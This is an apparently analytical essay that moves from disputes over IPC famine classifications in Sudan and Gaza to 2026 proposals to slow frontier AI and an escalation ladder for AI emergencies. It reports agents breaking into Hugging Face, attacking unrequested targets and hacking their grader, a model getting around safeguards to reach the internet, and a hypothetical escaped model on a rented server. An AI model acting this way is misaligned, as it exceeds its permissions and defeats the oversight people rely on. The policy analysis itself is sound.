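Lentz and colleagues interviewed 21 people who produce or use IPC figures, and many suspected that working groups inflate the numbers to attract money. If so, unusually many areas should be at or just above 20%. The researchers checked this with 9,394 area assessments from 2017 to 2023, covering 917 million people in 33 countries.

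Working groups usually round to the nearest 5%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the results to estimate how many areas would fall at each percentage if the 20% cut-off had no influence. They found 46% more areas than expected at 15%, the last step before phase 3, but 15% fewer at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. The shortfall at 20% was only 3% and not statistically significant. When working groups were in doubt, they seem to have kept areas out of phase 3, much as Old Bailey juries valued stolen goods just below the amount that made theft a capital crime.

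The manuscript version of the paper overstates the result when it concludes that 46% of areas in phase 2 should probably be in phase 3 or higher. If the number of areas at 15% was 46% above what the curve predicted, about a third of those areas were surplus, and phase 2 also includes areas with lower percentages.

For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the survey indicators the working groups had used, such as the variety of food households ate and whether they went hungry. If three indicators put 15%, 25% and 35% of an area's people in phase 3 or worse, for example, the researchers would compare the average, 25%, with the working group's figure. Across the sample, the averages implied that 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse, but the working groups had counted 226.9 million. The IPC may therefore have missed 66.2 million people, more than one in five of those in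 phase 3 or worse.

Lentz and colleagues attribute about 4.3 million people in this gap of 66.2 million, or 6.5%, to crowding below the cut-off, so reluctance to move an area into phase 3 is probably not the main cause of undercounting. Ambiguity seems to matter more. Working groups undercounted by more when the indicators disagreed, and they found no undercounting of people in phase 4 or worse, for which the guidance is clearer. If severity alone drove the undercounting, it should have been greatest in those phases.

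In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, says that committees fear being accused of exaggeration, "so, when in doubt, they undercount". Donors, who would pay for the response, are among the most likely to make that accusation. Their suspicion may lower the count without any public dispute, even though many of the aid agencies in the working groups would gain from a higher one.

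Nobody can observe the true number of hungry people, so the size of the gap depends on whether a simple average is a fair benchmark. A working group may know that one indicator is misleading in its country. Leaving out any single indicator did not change the overall result, but several could be wrong at once. Some groups may also have lowered their figures because they expected food aid. Only Afghanistan had enough data to test this, and the result was inconclusive.

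The IPC does not appear to have published a separate reply to the paper, but it had commissioned the underlying research. A summary from the IPC's website, reproduced by EDGE Lab (2024), had already reported that working groups identified fewer people in urgent need than the researchers' benchmarks implied, and had questioned whether findings from different places were comparable. In the month the paper came out, the Famine Review Committee defended the consensus method as the most suitable way to combine patchy evidence from a war zone. Lentz and colleagues also want to keep the method, but they suggest that working groups should explain figures that are far from the indicators.

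### Sudan in 2024

Sudan's army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. According to Common Dreams, a Reuters investigation found that the army-led government obstructed the IPC's work in 2024 and delayed by months a famine finding for Zamzam, a large camp for displaced people in North Darfur.

Sudan's agriculture minister suspended the country's participation in the IPC on 23 December 2024, the day before the IPC published its next report, according to Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024). In a letter, he accused the IPC of "issuing unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity". He objected that the report lacked recent malnutrition data and ignored a successful growing season, and he doubted that the IPC could collect data in RSF-held territory. The Foreign Ministry then called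 the analysis speculative and complained that the IPC had not consulted a government team before publishing, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024).

The IPC published its findings anyway. It identified famine in three camps in North Darfur, and among residents and displaced people in the Western Nuba Mountains. It projected famine in five more areas by May 2025, according to *Food and nutrition crisis deepens across Sudan*, a statement by the World Food Programme and two other UN agencies.

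The report responded to the objection about the harvest. According to Dabanga's *Famine declared in five areas of Sudan as govt withdraws from IPC*, it projected that hunger would worsen at a time of year when it normally eases, because of mass displacement, a collapsing economy and poor access for aid workers. A good harvest elsewhere does little for people in a camp where food cannot be delivered.

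The complaint about missing data is more reasonable, since war had made measurement difficult. But the IPC found famine only where it considered the data reliable, so the gaps were more likely to make it miss a famine than declare one wrongly. If Reuters' account of the delay over Zamzam is right, the government had also weakened the evidence it later criticised.

Later warnings about Sudan drew a response even without a new finding of famine. In October 2026, surveys of two camps in South Darfur found acute malnutrition among 38% and 30.8% of children, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Both figures are above the famine threshold, but malnutrition alone is not enough to establish famine, and the IPC warned of a growing risk. Within two weeks, Britain and 31 partners had called on both sides to lift their restrictions on aid, as allAfrica's *Famine Risk Is Rising in Sudan As 19.5 Million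 Face Acute Hunger* (2026) reports. In November, the Sudanese politician Yasir Arman accused both sides of hiding an imminent famine, according to Ncube's *Sudan Leader Claims War Sides Hide Famine* (2026).

### Gaza in August 2025

The IPC's finding on Gaza was only its fifth famine classification since 2004, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*. The analysts who met from 30 July to 4 August could not agree on a phase for Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. They placed 30% of its households in Catastrophe and rated malnutrition at phase 5, but they could not reach a conclusion about deaths, so they settled on "at least" phase 4.

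The IPC Famine Review Committee took over, and on 22 August it concluded with "reasonable evidence" that famine was under way. In its *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), the committee also judged conditions in neighbouring North Gaza to be similar or worse, but left that governorate unclassified because there was too little evidence.

Israel rejected the finding the same day. COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza, said the report relied on partial sources, many of them affiliated with Hamas, and ignored more than 10,000 aid trucks that had entered since May, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN-backed food security group declares famine in Gaza for first time* (2025). In September, COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a much more detailed critique, *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025). In December, the committee answered part of it in *Additional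 Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025).

The IPC's malnutrition threshold for famine is 30% of children when measured by weight-for-height and 15% when measured by upper-arm circumference. Israel said that the IPC had lowered the threshold from 30% to 15%, but the famine scholar Alex de Waal told the BBC that using the arm measurement was standard practice where full data were lacking. Israel also made a stronger, technical objection to the 15% figure. The committee's 15% assumes that, in the Middle East, weight-for-height identifies about 1.9 times as many malnourished children as the arm measurement. Israel analysed the data the IPC had cited and got a ratio of 1.3, which would put the threshold at about 23%.

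The committee defended its ratio, which came from the median results of nine regional surveys, but acknowledged that other calculation methods can give different answers. It added that it had used the 15% threshold in Gaza since March 2024, and that four of its five reviews had not led to a phase 5 malnutrition finding. This is good evidence that the committee did not change the rule to reach a famine finding, but does not establish that 15% was the right threshold.

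Israel noticed that the tables in the report's annex did not match its charts. According to the Israeli critique, the committee acknowledged on 30 August that it had used a larger, undisclosed dataset. Israel alleged serious distortions in that dataset and said that the July figures already published, which covered more than 15,700 children, showed malnutrition at 12.2%. The committee replied that aid agencies update the database almost daily, that it had separated early July from late July because the situation was changing fast, and that the discrepancies did not significantly alter the results. A monthly average can hide a rise within the month, but readers could not have checked the finding properly from the original annex.

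Israel also objected that many of the children had been measured at hospitals or in feeding programmes, where malnourished children might be overrepresented. The committee accepted that risk but thought the data were more likely to understate malnutrition. Most screening excluded children already in treatment, and many of those screened were receiving extra food. A representative survey might have settled the question. Aid organisations planned one during the ceasefire of early 2025, but the fighting resumed before they could conduct it.

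The objection about the number of deaths is harder to answer. The threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day would mean 100 deaths a day in a population of 500,000, and Israel pointed out that recorded deaths from malnutrition were far lower. The IPC's rules allow a famine finding when deaths have only probably reached the threshold, and records from a bombed health system are likely to be incomplete. Still, the committee did not address the point in its December statement.

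Other critics think the IPC requires too many deaths before it classifies a famine. *Rethinking current famine classification*, a letter in *The Lancet*, argues that the committee delayed its finding on Gaza because it lacked robust mortality data. According to Columbia Public Health's *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine*, deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold in major Dutch cities during the famine of 1944–45, but the increase would not meet today's threshold for young children.

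Israel also accused the committee of favouring the worse of two food surveys, overlooking a sharp fall in food prices from late July, and including members with partisan views. The committee partly answered the point about improving supplies by describing a cycle in Gaza in which restrictions raise malnutrition, the IPC issues a warning, more food enters, and restrictions return a few months later. A famine forecast may therefore not come true because it prompted more aid. This is a fair point, but it makes forecasts hard to prove wrong, so they need to explain clearly what would happen without more aid.

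After a ceasefire in October 2025, Israel let in more aid. By June 2026, only about 1% of Gaza's children were acutely malnourished, although one in eight was stunted, according to Global Issues' *Gaza* (2026). The committee has stood by its finding for July and August 2025. In July 2026 the IPC warned that more than two-thirds of Gazans could face acute hunger by the end of the year as agencies ran short of money, according to Reuters' *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements* (2026).

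### Where the disputes fall

No one has counted how often governments publicly contest each phase. The IPC made more than 10,000 area assessments between 2017 and 2023, and only two found famine. Sudan publicly rejected the famine finding of December 2024, and Israel publicly rejected the one of August 2025. This suggests that governments contest famine findings far more often than findings of phase 3 or 4, but journalists are also much more likely to report a dispute about famine.

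Israel's critique allows a closer comparison because it covers two phases for the same place and period. Israel argues that even the analysts' suggestion of phase 4 had no basis, but it devotes most of the critique to the committee's finding of famine. It says it did so because the famine finding broke the IPC's guidelines more seriously and came later, when supplies were improving.

Ambiguity increases along with severity at the top of the scale. A famine finding needs evidence about deaths, and recent famines have occurred in wars, where such evidence is hardest to collect. This ambiguity could explain part of the extra dispute.

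Some disputes also happen in private, within working groups, and the crowding at 15% suggests that the more cautious view often prevails. Governments can also keep a crisis off the scale by withholding data. According to Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*, 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for the 2026 Global Report on Food Crises had no usable figures on acute hunger, partly because of restrictions on collecting or sharing data. North Gaza avoided a famine finding for lack of evidence, while neighbouring Gaza Governorate, which had better data, was found to be in famine.

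People still dispute hunger classifications under the graded scale. The public disputes are concentrated at the famine phase, while a less visible distortion remains just below the 20% cut-off. But the lower phases allowed the IPC to issue warnings that led to more food for Gaza and diplomatic pressure over Sudan before anyone had established a famine.

The lower phases may attract less opposition partly because donors can ignore them. In 2023, estimates of the shortfall in funding for hunger-related needs ranged from 33% to 53%, according to Lentz and colleagues. Humanitarian funding then fell by 59%, according to Action Against Hunger (2026), while 266 million people faced high levels of acute hunger in 2025.

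## The 2026 steps to slow frontier AI development

The lower phases of the famine scale let analysts report a worsening crisis without forcing anyone to act. In late 2026, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed mild first steps for AI, including a short wait before a new model may help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a voluntary version of that wait on 30 November, too recently for any dispute over whether a model had met the trigger. But critics were already arguing about the response, and the wording of the trigger leaves much open to dispute.

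### From June to September

In June, Anthropic called for rules on what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would adjudicate. It also published evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It also said that AI could not yet design and build its own successor without people, an ability known as full recursive self-improvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as an unprecedented arms control regime for AI that would likely be difficult to achieve.

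In July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter about slowing AI development, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves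 for the success of the group, and the agents also tried to hack the program grading them.

Amodei expected people to dismiss the incident because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He replied that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A certifier would have trouble using this personal forecast. A trigger based on harm, such as the $100 million limit in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, comes too late to prevent the damage Amodei feared. Using a forecast as the trigger can allow a response in time, but anyone who would lose from the response can dispute the forecast.

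Amodei also rejected the idea that the break-in was one company's failure, and noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. This makes the essay harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor.

The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei ranked the possible international agreements, from bans on narrow dangerous uses, through testing before release and a limit on AI improving itself, to a full pause.

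Anthropic committed only to the first step, embedded evaluators, which was the only one it could take alone. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but without them outsiders would have to take a company's word that it had slowed down.

### The White House accord

President Trump, who had already ruled out "putting on brakes", met the heads of the big technology companies at the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration's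 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Trump had called the campaign for a slowdown a "hoax", but a government that saw no danger would have little need for an accord on safety controls. Amodei also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with recommending in the accord steps similar to embedded evaluators. The administration's main objection is therefore to a mandatory slowdown. It can say so openly under a voluntary accord, because no finding about a model would force it to stop anything.

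### The November proposals

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with more detailed proposals. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They called for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

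Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and wider pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

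| Measure | Trigger | What has to stop | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | For 14 days, using that model in research to make future models more capable | In place as an experiment |
| Legal waiting period | A developer has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | The same use, for 60 to 90 days at first | Amodei's proposal |
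| Common limits | A model would cross an agreed limit before developers met the milestone for monitoring | Going past the limit | Pachocki's proposal |
| Government block | A model poses an unacceptable risk to the public | Its release, training or use inside the company | Amodei's proposal |

These responses are much milder than a 90-day halt to all large training runs. During the waiting period, a company can still train other models, sell existing ones and do research with its previous best model. It could also use the new model for work that doesn't make future models more capable.

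Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, from November until at least January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz reports that OpenAI's September delay did follow an incident, in which an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet without permission.

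Anthropic's delay resembles the Obama administration's decision to withhold aid from Egypt without finding that a coup had occurred. The company chose the response itself, so it did not have to certify anything first and could decide when to end the delay. This avoids a dispute over the facts, but it means nobody outside Anthropic can say when the company ought to delay training again.

### Which models advance the frontier

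Anthropic's pledge and the proposed law have different triggers. Almost any improvement could "advance" the frontier, but only a large one gives a model "significantly greater" capabilities. The looser trigger has the shorter wait, which makes sense because a needless wait of 14 days does less harm than one of 90. A developer could avoid the stricter trigger by training a series of models that were each only slightly better than the last.

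"The frontier" is ambiguous too. If it means the best model anyone has built, Anthropic could skip the wait whenever a competitor was ahead. If it means Anthropic's own best model, the company would have to wait even when it was catching up. A new model may also be better at writing software but worse at chemistry, so someone has to decide which abilities count.

Standard tests could settle some of these questions, but the best models are becoming too capable for them to measure. In June, Anthropic cited a finding by METR that Claude Mythos Preview could work on a task for "at least" 16 hours. METR could not be more precise because the model was near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. If two models exceed the hardest test, the results cannot show which is better.

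### Measuring progress by pretraining loss

Pachocki wanted to base the common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's own figures gave competitors a clearer view of its progress.

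Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback on the results.

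凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, although their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, which should have made it the stronger model.

OpenAI released o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 in that order. A waiting period based on the capability score would have applied to o3 but not to GPT-4.5, which scored below o1. A waiting period based on loss would not have applied to o3, because GPT-4.5 had already achieved a lower loss. A developer that could choose the measure after training each model could therefore have avoided the wait for both GPT-4.5 and o3 without misreporting any results.

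Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a loss limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable but would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still consider loss harder to game than a written safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

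The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Developers trying to avoid a badly chosen trigger could therefore make their models more dangerous.

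Pachocki had already named some of these problems. According to Larsen and colleagues, his post acknowledged that loss is hard to compare between companies, misses advances made outside pretraining and doesn't correspond to specific dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how low loss can go. So Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less about the facts than about how heavily to rely on loss. Each works for a company that a limit could slow, and the capability scores Kaplan uses to argue against loss are Anthropic's own. That is a good reason to have outsiders calculate any measure that starts a wait.

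Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three more: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together they would be harder to game, but a developer could dispute how to combine them if their results conflicted. The speedup in AI research is also particularly hard to measure. METR spent months studying it inside Anthropic, and both METR and the company's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for accelerated research. The company announced that it had done so four days later.

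Anthropic could avoid much of this argument by starting its 14-day wait whenever any one of the measures reached a new high. This rule would cause more false alarms, but each would restrict use for only two weeks. The same rule is harder to justify for a 90-day wait.

### Why training compute may not settle it

Regulators could instead count the calculations used to train a model. Computing power depends on chips and electricity, which are difficult to hide. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

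But Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网. A waiting period that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed some of the models it was meant to cover. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute as a measure, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a count of operations does not measure.

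Suppose better methods let a developer build the same model with a third of the computing power. A limit of 10^26 operations would then allow a model that used to need 3 × 10^26. To keep the limit equally strict, regulators would have to lower it to about 3.3 × 10^25, and developers could object to every reduction.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored groups might soon have enough of it to build dangerous models. Another commenter replied that the disclosure covered "most" models, so the most capable ones may have used more. The commenter roughly estimated that a model as good as the original Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the latest methods. These are guesses by outsiders, but they suggest that compute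 can still help identify the largest projects. It is much less useful for deciding whether one model is better than another.

### What a developer must stop doing

Even if everyone agreed that a model had met the trigger, a developer could dispute what the wait forbids. Anthropic promises not to use the new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but whether research fits that description depends on what the researchers intend. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. That work helps improve the next model, but so does much safety research, and an engineer could honestly call the same project safety or capabilities work.

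In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work to escape it. The simplest solution is to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield decided against this because it would prevent companies from using their remaining computing power to improve safety. However, they would rather restrict some harmless work than let harmful work through.

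The starting date could also cause disputes. Anthropic counts 14 days from the end of training, but a developer may keep training a model after the first usable version exists. If a version of this rule became law, a developer could declare training complete early, so that the 14 days passed while staff were still preparing the model for use. It could also use an unfinished version for research before the 14 days began, unless the law covered that too.

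Embedded evaluators could check some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If the share of research done by the newest model rose during the 14 days, the evaluators would have a reason to ask why.

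However, in Amodei's plan the evaluators verify and report, while Anthropic still decides whether a model advances the frontier. If the company could redact their reports, as it did METR's October assessment, they might be able to tell the public that it had broken its promise but not publish the proof.

### Critics who want a longer wait

Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build superintelligent AI, fully accepts the danger but objects to how little Anthropic is doing about it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing else advances during a 14-day wait for each generation. The waits would then gain 84 days in total. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome,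 whatever its competitors do.

Even 84 days may overestimate the delay, because researchers could keep working during each wait with the previous best model, which would be only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for safety research.

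The AI Futures Project favors a waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates for a 14-day wait are about two weeks and four weeks. In the same model, Anthropic's delay to pretraining gains only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure also excludes the benefit of the security problems that staff fixed during the delay.

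All these estimates come from the same group's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also assume that developers observe the wait in every generation, and that the wait covers every improvement, however small. If developers successfully argued that some models did not count as advances, the delays would be shorter.

Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He too accepts that there is a danger but rejects a severe response to it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But Karnofsky's account of the old pause rule suggests that a company that badly wants to avoid stopping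 will be slow to reach that conclusion.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he thinks the danger is greater than Amodei admits, and he objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small. He also doubts Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices, because the strategy encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well.

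Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected that a few firms would write the rules. His complaint is about who controls the response, and it would apply whether or not the danger were real. It has some merit, since the trigger, the measures and the length of the wait came from two of the companies that the rules would cover. A smaller competitor might reasonably fear a definition of "frontier" that suited the leading companies. Amodei's proposal for a qualified government agency partly addresses this, provided that the agency does not depend on those companies for technical advice.

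### Competition and the length of the wait

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted one of 14 days for Anthropic alone. The Straits Times attributed the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competition with other laboratories. Anthropic had listed its shares weeks earlier, and they had briefly fallen below their offer price. Häggström similarly concludes that Amodei will not accept the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same.

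Amodei is willing to accept a longer wait if competitors share it, which suggests that competitive pressure is a factor, as does Karnofsky's openness to an industry-wide slowdown. The evidence is fairly weak, because Amodei risks little by recommending a law when Congress is not about to pass one.

The contest model gives a rough idea of how much more dispute a longer wait would attract. Suppose opponents lose 25 from a 14-day wait and supporters gain 100. A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long, so suppose opponents lose 107. In Gould and Bostock's estimates, the longer wait delays superintelligence 3.4 times as much, so suppose supporters gain 340. Opponents' effort then rises from 4 to about 20, but the probability of certification falls only from 0.8 to 0.76. If supporters' stakes stayed at 100, the probability would fall to 0.48.

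A longer wait could provoke nearly five times as much opposition and still take effect almost as often, if its supporters also fight harder. They may not, because few members of the public would lobby for a delay of a few months. If an agency could also extend the wait, developers would resist the first finding harder, as they would the first in a series of steps leading to a severe response. Lifland expects contested judgements whenever a government can block a model, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to avoid such judgements. He would still give the government that power, because the alternative is to let the companies judge themselves.

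## Designing an escalation ladder for AI emergencies

Most of the proposals from late 2026 offer either a short wait before a developer can use a new model or a government power to block it, with little in between. An escalation ladder would add intermediate steps. Regulators of factories, mines and nursing homes have long used such ladders, so there is a theory of how they should work and some evidence of whether they do.

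### Responsive regulation and graduated sanctions

In 1992 the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out responsive regulation, the best-known theory of graduated enforcement. They pictured it as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and, if the company keeps refusing to comply, moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of the company's licence. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes a presumption in favour of trying the lower steps until they fail.

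Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator with only an extreme sanction will rarely use it. If an agency's one real power is to take a television station off the air, it can justify doing so politically and morally only after an extraordinary offence, and the station knows this. Very strict laws can therefore lead to little regulation, much as the death penalty led Old Bailey juries to convict less often.

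The theory still needs an extreme sanction at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite expected a taller pyramid to produce more cooperation at its base, because companies would know what could happen if they kept refusing. The contest model seems to predict the opposite, since the chance of a severe later step makes even a mild first one contentious. The predictions differ because escalation has a different cause in each case. A company climbs the pyramid by refusing to comply, so it can avoid the harshest sanction by cooperating. In an AI emergency, the danger itself may require the next step, and a developer that cooperated fully could still lose its training runs. It would then have a reason to resist from the start, so an AI ladder has to reward cooperation in some other way.

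In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found graduated penalties in communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for centuries. The first penalties were "surprisingly low", but they could rise as far as banishment. People who usually followed the rules might break one during a bad year, and a large fine could make them resentful and less willing to obey later. Getting caught also hurt the offender's reputation and reassured everyone else that cheating was risky.

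These communities could detect cheating with little effort. Where farmers took turns to irrigate, the next farmer in line was already waiting by the canal and would notice if the previous one ran over time. AI developers cannot see inside each other's data centres, so an escalation ladder for AI has to include inspections.

### What later tests found

In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) looked for graduated sanctions in the records of 24 historical commons. Graduated sanctions made up 7% of all sanctions in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and 0% in England. Many Dutch and Spanish rules had no penalty attached. The study covered only long-lasting commons, so it cannot show whether graduated penalties would have saved the ones that failed. It also counted only written penalties, so it would have missed informal warnings between neighbours. Even so, it shows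 that communities can manage a shared resource for centuries with hardly any formal escalation ladder.

A laboratory experiment gave more support to Ostrom's idea. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) had participants share a resource under graduated or strict penalties, and the graduated penalties worked better in the long term.

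The evidence from businesses is mixed. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how firms perceived an agency's behaviour during investigations. They found little sign that the agency became tougher when firms resisted and milder when they cooperated. Where it did, there was slight evidence that firms behaved better, but their attitudes did not change. *Enhanced Enforcement Outcomes Through a Responsive Regulation Approach to Sales Tax Enforcement* reports good results from a quasi-experiment in which officials worked closely with businesses that had evaded sales tax and put off harsher penalties for those that cooperated.

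Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Sending a Message*, ran a field experiment with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted building contractors to get certified in lead-paint safety. They sent letters to 20,000 contractors in California. One version offered information, and the others stressed the risk of an inspection, the business advantages of certification, or the contractor's role in protecting the community. The letter about inspections raised compliance most, although the agency had no extra inspectors. This counts against starting with gentle persuasion, but the only threat was an inspection, which would be a low rung on most ladders.

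Using data on American mines from 2004 to 2009, *Regulation Enforcement* found that higher penalties did not improve safety when inspections did not increase. Accidents fell significantly once inspections increased as well.

The chance of detection therefore seems to matter at least as much as the size of the penalty. But all these studies measured whether people obeyed a rule or cooperated, not how hard they disputed a finding of fact, so they offer only indirect support for an AI escalation ladder.

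### A ladder for a suspected loss of control

Suppose again that an engineer at a hosting company finds a rented server running a model that nobody there installed. The table shows how a five-rung ladder might deal with it. The percentages and time limits are illustrative.

| Response | Trigger | Standard of proof | Certifier | Time limit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve logs and notify the agency | A model seems to be running or acting outside its authorised systems | 5% | The company that notices | Notify within 24 hours; keep logs for 30 days | That company |
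| 2. Outside inspection | The developer cannot promptly explain the evidence | 20% | The agency's duty inspector | 7 days | The agency |
| 3. Restrict the model | The model acted outside its operators' control | 40% | Three technical experts | 14 days | The developer, with compensation for a false alarm |
| 4. Pause the developer's large training runs | The fault probably affects models still in training | 60% | Three different experts, with a judge's approval | 30 days | The developer, with compensation for a false alarm |
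| 5. Shut down compute more widely | Copies are spreading and narrower measures cannot stop them | 75% | The head of the agency, with a judge's approval | 7 days | The public |

The host notifies the agency, cuts the server's network connection and leaves the files in place. If the developer has no good explanation, an inspector compares the files with the developer's own model and reads both companies' logs. If the files match and it appears from the logs that an AI agent moved them, the experts can take that model out of service and disconnect the machines it could reach, while the developer's other models keep running.

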